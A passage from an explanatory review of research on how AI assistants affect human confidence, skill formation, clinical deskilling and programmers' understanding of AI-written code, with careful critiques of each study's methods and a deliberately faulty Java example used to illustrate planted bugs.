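The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only guided hints on the puzzle produced a significant difference in grades. The standard chatbot also lacked the quizzes and summaries that the other three offered, and it gave longer answers, so the style of conversation may not explain the whole difference. A self-rating of 4.65 out of 5 also cannot be converted into a predicted grade, so it is impossible to say how overconfident anyone was.

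Most importantly, every participant used AI, so the results show that some chatbots teach better than others, but not that a standard chatbot leaves people with less understanding, or more false confidence, than a textbook would. Experiments that quiz developers after they learn a programming library with or without AI are better suited to that comparison.

### Why a fluent answer feels like understanding

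The form of the answers may partly explain misplaced confidence. Koch describes experiments with 301 participants in which Steyvers and colleagues varied a language model's explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the calibration example, this would be like adding a few points to every rating, whether the answer was right or wrong. Koch suggests that people take length as a sign of expertise, and that they find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or just read a smooth one.

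The feeling of understanding also seems to affect trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested a language model's written explanations of charts that show how an AI system reached its decisions. People who read the explanations felt they understood the system's decisions better, and they trusted the system more. A statistical analysis indicated that the gain in felt understanding accounted for the gain in trust. Trust gained this way is appropriate only if people really do understand more, and their ratings of their own understanding cannot show whether they do.

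When people work through a hard problem alone, they get stuck, which is a sign that they have not understood something. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how fluent, instant answers remove much of that signal, and reports that this encourages people, especially novices, to accept an answer without verifying it. This explanation fits the results of Eleftheriou and colleagues, whose guided-hints and explain-back chatbots restore some of the difficulty.

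People may also pick up confidence from the AI system. Koch cites a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the system expressed, and stayed higher after they no longer had the system. That would be a problem with models that developers have, in effect, trained to sound sure.

However, Koch also cites research by von Zahn and colleagues, who found that explanations that show people where their reasoning differs from the model's can improve their judgment of what they know. A manager who first wrote their own definition of a cancelled customer and then compared it with the agent's would have had a fair chance of spotting the circular label.

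### When developers misjudged their speed

People in this debate often cite a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, although it measured speed rather than understanding. METR studied experienced developers working on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

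In a 2026 update, METR said that newer tools probably sped developers up rather than slowing them down, but that its new data were weak evidence of how much. Many developers had become unwilling to take on tasks they might have to do without AI, so the tasks left in the study were no longer typical.

The developers' misjudgment is still instructive, because they were experts doing work they knew well and were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. But the trial did not test whether they understood the code that AI had written for them, and a developer can misjudge how long the work took while understanding every line.

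### From confidence to less checking

The usual evidence that confidence leads to less checking is a survey by Lee and colleagues, in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. For each one, the workers said whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do it, or to evaluate the AI's output, reported more. General trust in AI did not predict how much critical thinking they reported.

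These results complicate the idea that overconfident people check less, since belief in one's own ability went with more scrutiny. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Overestimating oneself can therefore lead to under-reliance, while overestimating the AI is the more likely cause of over-reliance. Participants in the first ChatGPT study overestimated the AI, expecting it to solve about four more problems than it did.

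In Akgun and Toker's own survey of 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye, students who were more confident in working with AI were no more likely to report critical thinking once the analysis accounted for their habits. Students who divided the work sensibly between themselves and the tool, or reworked its output with their own ideas, were more likely to report it, but these links were weak, with simple correlations below 0.2. The students answered questions about their general habits, and their confidence in themselves, in the AI and in their evaluation of its output merged into a single measure. The distinctions that Lee and colleagues found may appear only when people think about a particular task.

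Both surveys relied on self-report, and they do not establish that confidence lets errors through. They recorded correlations, so people may check less because they trust the AI, or trust it because they have stopped checking and no longer see its mistakes. Workers may also have been right to think less about some tasks, if the AI did them reliably.

Above all, workers who say they thought critically may be wrong about that too. Akgun and Toker tried to screen out empty answers by asking students which tactics they had used and excluding those who could name none, but naming a tactic does not show that it caught any problems. The manager with the customer analysis could have read every page, compared the charts with the text, and honestly reported evaluating the output without asking where the label came from.

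## What happens to skill when the work is delegated

People can be wrong about how much they have learned, but a test taken without the AI can measure it. Scores earned while the AI is available can't, because they combine what the person can do with what the tool can do. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, keeps the two apart with a simple notation. *Y* is the immediate output, such as an essay, a program or a page of answers. *K*₀ is what a person can do unassisted before a period of AI use, and *K*₁ is what the same person can do unassisted afterwards, so the amount learned is

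Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀.

The quality of the work (*Y*) can rise while the amount a person learns from it (Δ*K*) stays the same or falls. Learning researchers knew this long before chatbots. Practice that feels hard, because people have to recall things and correct their own mistakes, often produces more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly. An assistant that takes over the hard part improves the work but removes some of that practice.

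Finding errors is also a skill. If people who delegate work never learn it, or lose it, then *m*, the share of hidden errors that get past every check, goes up.

### Two chatbots in a maths class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. It ran in autumn 2023, in about fifty classrooms and over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a second used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions, and a third had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

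Fan gives the results as percentage differences from the group without AI. If that group's average is set at 100, they look like this:

| | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 227 | No detectable deficit |

The practice column is *Y*, and the exam column is *K*₁. Because Bastani and colleagues assigned students to the three groups at random, *K*₀ should have been about the same in each, so a gap in exam scores estimates a gap in Δ*K*. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think both chatbots were working very well.

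The 17% drop reflects a failure to gain skill rather than deskilling. The students were all studying these topics in class, so most of them probably knew more maths at the end than at the start, but those with the ordinary chatbot learned the least.

The hint-giving chatbot was also less successful than its practice scores suggest. Its users more than doubled their practice scores, but the researchers could not show that they did any better or worse in the exam than students with no AI. They may still have done worse by an amount the study did not detect. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that the team worried about people who use the tools "as a crutch" and never build the skills they need to use them well.

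### Developers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar test on working programmers. The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program keeps several jobs going at once instead of waiting for each to finish. Half of them could use an AI assistant, and all of them had written instructions and web search.

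After a warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, could see the participant's code, and would write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the Trio concepts they had just used. The questions covered debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. None required writing code, because people can easily fix syntax errors with a search or an AI query.

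The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 between those averages. Either way, the gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time.

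The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 participants without it ran out of time on the second task and everyone with it completed both. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group had been clearly faster, but the people without AI had kept getting stuck on Python details unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details for the main study, which probably reduced the time AI saved.

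The quiz gap was widest on debugging, the skill a person most needs when an AI's code is wrong. People who worked without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for people who used AI, and more of their errors came from misusing Trio. One such error appears when a program creates an asynchronous job and never waits for its result. Someone who has tracked down that error is better prepared for a quiz question about it. Shen and Tamkin think this experience explains much of the difference, but they could not test the idea because they did not vary the number of errors people encountered.

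They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
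| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Weighted by number of people, the top three patterns average about 69% and the bottom three about 33%. So the 12 people who used the assistant to understand things did about as well as the group without AI, and the other 12 account for the AI group's whole deficit.

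Participants chose their own way of working, so the table isn't reliable advice on how to use AI. A programmer who was already familiar with asynchronous code may have been more likely both to ask conceptual questions and to do well on the quiz. Only two people followed the best-scoring pattern. Anthropic therefore makes no causal claim about the patterns.

According to the paper's table, 29 of the 52 participants had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior" and press reports also call them junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The finding is therefore about people who are new to a tool, including senior developers who take up an unfamiliar library.

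### Students who learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite result. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the students could use AI and had a ChatGPT account already open on their computers. Staff watched the room. Everyone then answered five questions without any help. About a week later, they came back for a ten-question test and another essay, which the researchers had not told them about.

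Students without AI scored 56.3% on the first test, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, the students without AI scored 50.0%, and the AI group's advantage had shrunk to 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations). This later advantage was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068).

The immediate gain should be discounted somewhat because students with AI access broke the rules more often during the test, for instance by looking things up. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted to this, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating on that test cannot explain the later gain.

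Much of the contrast between the students and the developers comes from what they asked AI to do. Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT logs and found that 61% of the students who used it had it only support their own work, mostly by explaining concepts. Another 27% also had it do some of the work, and 9% only had it do the work. Half of the developers relied on the assistant to write or repair their code. If explanations help learning and delegation hurts it, AI's average effect on learning should be worse among the developers.

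The students' later results fit this account, though loosely. Graders rated the first essays of those who only had ChatGPT do the work 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI. A week later, when these students had to write alone, the advantage was gone. On the later test, they scored 0.24 standard deviations below the group without AI, while students who used ChatGPT only for support scored 0.24 above it. But 9% of the users is about six students, and the difference in their test scores could easily be due to chance.

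Handing over some of the work did not seem to matter if people also asked for explanations. Students who did both scored highest on the first test, and the developers who had the assistant write code and then questioned it did best on the Trio quiz.

The two experiments also gave people different reasons to delegate. The developers received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could. The students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, and finishing early gained them little because they had to stay until the session was nearly over. In the tests, the students mostly had to recall facts and mechanisms, while the developers had to find faults in code. A chatbot that explains things clearly may prepare people better for recall than for finding faults.

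Because people choose how to use AI, the better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign them to be steered towards particular uses. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, including the Turkish trial. In four, learners steered towards using AI for support scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than other users of the same tool. In a fifth, students learned no more from a tutor designed to support learning than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. So the way people use AI probably affects what they learn, but designers have no sure method of changing how people use it.

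### Fractions, reading and logic puzzles

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants first practised on a series of problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. Everyone then got three more problems to do without the assistant. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

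| | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / no AI | Skipped, after AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. Exclusions removed six of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it, so the comparison group lost far more of its weakest members.

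In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short pretest before introducing the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 points, which is about 0.2 standard deviations. Each person had three problems, so this gap amounts to one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The gap in skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance, which weakens the claim about persistence in the paper's title. The reading experiment found more skipping after AI use, but that experiment was the smallest of the three.

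In the second experiment, 61% of the people with access to AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%. The comparison group had also practised without AI, but solved 77%.

Having a chatbot without using it is unlikely to have improved anyone's skill with fractions, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The pretest did not detect this, perhaps because it consisted of three easy problems. Similar self-selection could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, and between the patterns in the Trio study.

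Liu and colleagues also had to trust participants to follow the request not to use other AI tools. In two of Shen and Tamkin's online pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the main study recorded screens.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports still weaker effects in a study of logic puzzles. The 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and lowered the score by a fraction of a point. The simulated helper was always right, so the study is more about help in general than about generative AI.

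All three groups improved between the first and last phases. People without help gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help gained 1.66, and those with cheap help gained 1.32. The difference between no help and cheap help was significant only by a lenient standard (one-sided *p* below 0.10). In the last phase the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the no-help group.

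Wu and colleagues also measured the share of their time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help. People who spent a larger share working alone improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. This is only an association, and the 95% interval barely excludes zero (estimate 0.125, interval 0.002 to 0.246). It fits the other experiments, in which people who kept doing the thinking tended to learn more.

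### Skills people already had

The people in all of these experiments were learning or practising something. Doctors who have carried out a procedure for years, by contrast, already have a skill to lose.

The most cited evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Several hospitals now use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

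Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients.

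The rate could have fallen for reasons other than lost skill. The study was observational and compared two periods, so the review lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. The mix of patients matters because those aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Once the system was in place, it was a matter of chance which patients were examined with AI, according to The Hospitalist, so it is unlikely that doctors kept the AI for their harder cases.

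The Hospitalist also reports that the rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which the researchers took as a sign that even very skilled doctors can be affected. But extreme results are partly luck, so a centre with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a more ordinary rate in the next, even if nothing has changed.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Doctors who get used to AI's help may look less carefully on the days without it, and could start looking carefully again. The researchers concluded that the result suggested a negative effect on doctors' "behaviour".

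A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that any effect is temporary. The researchers measured how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

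| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but almost none of that gain remained afterwards once the analysis adjusted for the patients' characteristics.

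Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the system, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian study has weaknesses too. It counted larger polyps instead of confirmed adenomas, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Its results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a modest decline.

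Two other studies offer evidence against deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of data from Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after an AI system was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called those data a "reassuring signal". But doctors also improve with three years of practice, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

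Hospitals that record detection rates may notice a loss of skill, but many workplaces measure nothing similar. If a firm's accountants left the accounts for buildings and machinery to specialised software, after ten years they might no longer be able to do the calculations or recognise a wrong figure. Nobody would find out until the software failed or the firm stopped using it.

The colonoscopy systems in these studies only mark spots on a screen while the doctor does the examination, and they are not generative AI. A chatbot that writes a whole report takes over more of the work, so people who use one might lose more skill. But they can also ask the chatbot to explain what it did.

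### From small experiments to the whole population

None of this evidence can show whether AI is making people in general more or less skilled. Fan attributes this to a mismatch between two kinds of data. AI companies have records of millions of conversations showing what people ask for and get, but those people never take a test without the AI. Experiments include such a test, but each has involved at most about a thousand people in one setting, usually for an hour or two.

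Fan cites one such record, Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations. In about 47% of them, students asked for something and took the result with little further engagement. That sounds like the delegation that went badly in the experiments, but a student who asks for a finished summary may already know the subject or may study it carefully afterwards. Nobody has checked whether students who use AI this way learn less.

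The experiments also found different average effects. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that gave students AI while they were learning and then tested them without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those studies used systems designed or restricted for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when people use an ordinary chatbot to get through their work. Results for professionals are also mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

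Another gap is that most of the experiments tested people within minutes. Fan cites one exception, a trial by Barcaui with 120 students, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Contractor and Reyes found a gain after a week. Nobody has followed people for the years it takes to become a competent programmer or doctor.

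Laboratory sessions also fix how long people spend on a task, which they normally decide for themselves. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result does not mean that widespread use of AI will raise learning, because many students probably use AI to finish sooner. Fan describes data from an online learning platform that suggest this is happening. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores fell on later supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. The data cover 3.2 million interactions, but all from a single platform, and nobody assigned students to use ChatGPT, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

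Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to tests taken without AI, both immediately and after a delay. Such a study would have to be large, because effects in everyday life are probably smaller than in experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each. An effect of 0.1 would take about 1,600 people in each group. The Trio study had 26 in each, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or larger.

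## Code that works but that its owners cannot explain

The quiz in the Trio experiment tested what developers had learned about a library, not whether they could explain the program they had just handed in. Being able to explain a working program matters because someone usually has to alter it later, when tax rules change, customers ask for new features, or faults come to light after months of use.

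### A theory in the programmers' heads

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in a 1985 essay, *Programming as Theory Building*, that a program includes both its text and a "theory" held by its programmers. By this he meant their knowledge of how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, why each piece is the way it is, and how it could meet a new demand.

Naur described a group that tried to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The new group had the compiler's full source code, thorough documentation and advice from the original group. They still proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler already had and would have spoiled its design. The original group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

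Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) applies Naur's idea to software written with AI. In an entrepreneurship course Storey taught, one student team got stuck in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

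Programmers have long used the term technical debt for the extra work that messy code causes later. Storey uses cognitive debt for the erosion of a team's shared understanding, and intent debt for goals and reasons that nobody wrote down. People who write code themselves, even badly, form at least a partial picture of how it works, whereas people who accept generated code may not. The members of a team need to understand enough between them to change a system safely, though Storey doesn't expect any one person to understand all of it.

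Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, apply the term "cognitive debt" to individuals as well as teams, and measure the debt against what their present or future work requires them to understand. A script that nobody will open again therefore carries no debt, however little its owner understands it. A team's debt can rise sharply in a day if the one developer who understood the billing code resigns.

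Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 practitioner sources, such as blog posts and company articles. The writers describe debt that builds up unnoticed while tests pass and becomes apparent when someone has to change or explain the code. The researchers searched specifically for accounts of lost understanding and report no frequencies, so their review doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Planted faults

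Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people understand a program less well when a model helped write it. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The three small Java tasks were to remove the line break at the end of a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices. Each participant solved one task alone and one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third.

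The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They waited until participants had read the task description before telling them whether they could use the chatbot, and did not tell them that a comprehension test would follow. If a solution failed the researchers' own tests, the participant got a hint and had to revise the solution.

A researcher then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The participant had to find them without any outside help. All the programs still compiled, so no error message gave a fault away. This invented version of the first task contains one fault of the kind they planted:

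```java
static String removeLineBreak(String s) {
    if (s.endsWith("\r\n")) return s.substring(0, s.length() - 2);
    if (s.endsWith("\n"))   return s.substring(0, s.length() - 2);
    return s;
}
```

Windows marks a line break with two characters, `\r\n`, while Linux and macOS use one, `\n`. The second `if` should therefore cut off one character, but it cuts off two, so "hello" followed by a Linux line break comes back as "hell". The faulty line looks right because it is nearly identical to the correct line above it. Anyone who knows why the program treats the two cases separately has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

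| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with the chatbot | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found (adjusted estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

People finished 20% faster with their own code and found 11% more faults in it than in the code they had produced with the chatbot. The 11% is relative; the absolute difference is 8.5 percentage points, or about one extra fault for every three people.

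Oertel and colleagues report no separate significance test for either figure. They tested a combined measure, the seconds a person needed per fault found. By that measure people were 22% faster with their own code than with the chatbot-assisted code (*p* = 0.043), and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 38%. The effect could therefore be considerable or next to nothing. The comparison with unseen code is much clearer: people needed 52% less time per fault in code they had produced with the chatbot (*p* < 0.001). Prompting a model and fitting its answer into a program evidently teaches people something about the result. (One sentence in the paper says that people took 268% longer with their own code than with unseen code. Its figures show the reverse, with unseen code taking 2.68 times as long.)

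Some of the advantage of self-written code may come from memory. The researchers asked participants whether they had found each fault by remembering the original line. Judging by their answers, people found roughly 74 faults in their own code from memory and 50 in some other way. In the chatbot-assisted code, they found about 38 from memory and 74 in some other way, so memory could account for the whole lead. A person can remember that a line used to end in 1 without knowing why it did, and such memories fade. However, when people spotted a fault from memory, we can't tell whether they could also have worked it out.

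Participants also solved tasks faster with the chatbot, taking 14 minutes 31 seconds on average, compared with 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. The time saved was about twenty times the extra half-minute spent finding faults, though it might not make up for one missed fault in an invoice system.

The experiment was very different from ordinary software work. Each task required a single method (one named block of code), and people looked for the faults in the same session. A real system can have thousands of methods, and its programmers may return to a method after a year. The gap could be wider in such a system because there is more to know, or narrower because people also forget code they wrote themselves.

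The model was also weak for 2026. It was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B that ran on the researchers' own hardware with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In ten attempts, it never solved the grading task from the description alone. Five participants said mistakes they made while programming had later helped them find the faults. A stronger model would probably leave people with fewer mistakes to learn from, although Oertel and colleagues point out that its code might be closer to what developers expect and so easier to follow.

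### When an agent edits the files

A coding agent takes over more of the work than a chatbot because it edits the program's files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half had an agent. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, general examples of syntax, so they had to write the game themselves. The study had no group that worked without AI.

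The students then answered questions about their own code, which they could no longer see apart from the snippets in the questions.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | below 0.001 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if it changed in this way? | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

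A student who guessed would get half of the snippet questions right, so the students with the agent barely recognised their own programs. The questions about purpose and about changes test comprehension more directly than the snippet questions do. On those, the agent's users were worse at explaining their code but no worse at predicting how it would behave. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves.

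Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, this time using only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that two effects cancelled out. The agent's users started from a more complete game, which raised their performance on the new task by about 18 percentage points, but they understood the game less well, which lowered their performance by about 20.

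The 20-point loss is the less certain of the two estimates. It assumes that, apart from the background knowledge the researchers measured, no other factor, such as diligence, made some students better at both understanding and extending their code. The direct comparison shows only that the agent's users understood their programs less well but were no worse at extending them.

Storey warns that cognitive debt stays invisible because teams feel they understand a system better than they do. The experiments support this only in part. In both, people who rated their understanding higher also tended to do better on the test. Everyone might still have rated themselves too high, and 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings in the study by Oertel and colleagues reported no difference between their two programs. But many people evidently know that they are accepting code they don't fully understand. Balepur's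 students recognised that the agent left them with a weaker grasp of their code, and they preferred using the agent anyway. One of Oertel's participants described the check on one program as "tests pass, zap, done", and called the rest a problem for their future self.

### Changing somebody else's program

Professional developers spend much of their time on code that other people wrote. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students an unfamiliar sports application of 3,818 lines. Each student added one feature without AI and then another with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor, with up to 30 minutes for each. After each feature, they answered questions about the application.

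With Copilot, the students passed 7.2 of 13 automated tests on average, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on the questions after using Copilot and 52% after working without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot by pasting in its first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

The paper's title is accurate, since the students became faster without becoming wiser, but the study does not show that Copilot reduced their understanding. It is also too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Everyone worked without Copilot first. By the second round they already knew the application, which should have raised their scores, but they were also more tired, which could have lowered them.

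Qiao and colleagues split 15 students into two groups by how they scored after using Copilot. After writing some of the code, the higher scorers had gone back to look at it 4.7 times as often as the others. Checking may have helped them understand, or students who already understood more may have known what to check. With only 15 students, the result is worth testing in a larger study but is not strong enough to act on.

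*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, which later papers describe in conflicting ways. Tavantzis and colleagues write that its "AI-steered" participants showed a "significantly lower" ability to explain and transfer what they knew. Oertel and colleagues write that the experiment found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI. The original paper supports Oertel and colleagues' account of the main comparison.

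In one experiment, researchers asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop, with or without ChatGPT, and then to add a login function without any help. Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT and 4 of the 10 without it succeeded at the registration task. Comprehension scores, based on a sketch of the system and multiple-choice questions, averaged 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without it on a scale from 0 to 1. One student from the ChatGPT group and two from the other group completed the login task.

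Alakmeh and colleagues then sorted the students into three types by how much they seemed to rely on AI. The eight "AI-steered" students scored 0.36 on comprehension, compared with 0.76 for the ten students who checked that they understood a plan before using it and 0.73 for the three who needed no AI. The paper describes these as patterns and does not test them for significance.

The low score is also hard to interpret because the researchers used the comprehension results, including the quality of the sketches, to help decide each student's type. The AI-steered students were therefore chosen partly for poor comprehension, so a low score was to be expected. Three of the eight were also in the group without ChatGPT, so using AI during the experiment cannot explain those three students' scores.

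The four experiments may have produced different results because their comparison groups did different work. In Oertel's and Balepur's studies, that group had written the program they were tested on, and people with more AI help knew their programs less well. In the other two, nearly all the code came from somebody else whether or not people had AI, and researchers detected no difference in understanding. AI may therefore mainly remove the understanding people gain by writing code themselves. If so, a firm loses more understanding when it uses AI to build a new system that nobody yet understands than to maintain an old one. The samples are small, so this is only a plausible reading.

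### What a 99% figure can bear

Most evidence from working developers is self-reported. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding tools, most of them software engineers. In the survey, 99.1% said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards.

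The first figure means "at least once", which is a low bar for people who use these tools every day. Take a developer who accepts ten pieces of AI code on each of 230 working days, or 2,300 in a year. If only one piece in 500 had a subtle bug that later came to light, the chance of having accepted at least one would be

1 − (499/500)^2300 ≈ 99%.

The survey result is therefore compatible with AI code that is nearly always fine, and also with code that is much worse. In the survey, 78.5% of respondents said the problem had happened more than once or twice, but most programmers could probably say the same of code they wrote themselves or took from a colleague, so the survey can't show that AI code is worse.

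Self-reports can show that an experience is common and give some idea of people's habits. Only 25% of the respondents said they read every line of AI code thoroughly before running it. That share was 10% to 13% among those with up to seven years of programming experience and at least 50% among those with eight years or more.

People who said they read more carefully also reported accepting fewer buggy pieces of code, with a correlation of −0.53. Careful reading may well catch bugs, but both measures are self-reported. Someone who takes pride in being careful may remember fewer lapses, and people can't report bugs that haven't been discovered yet.

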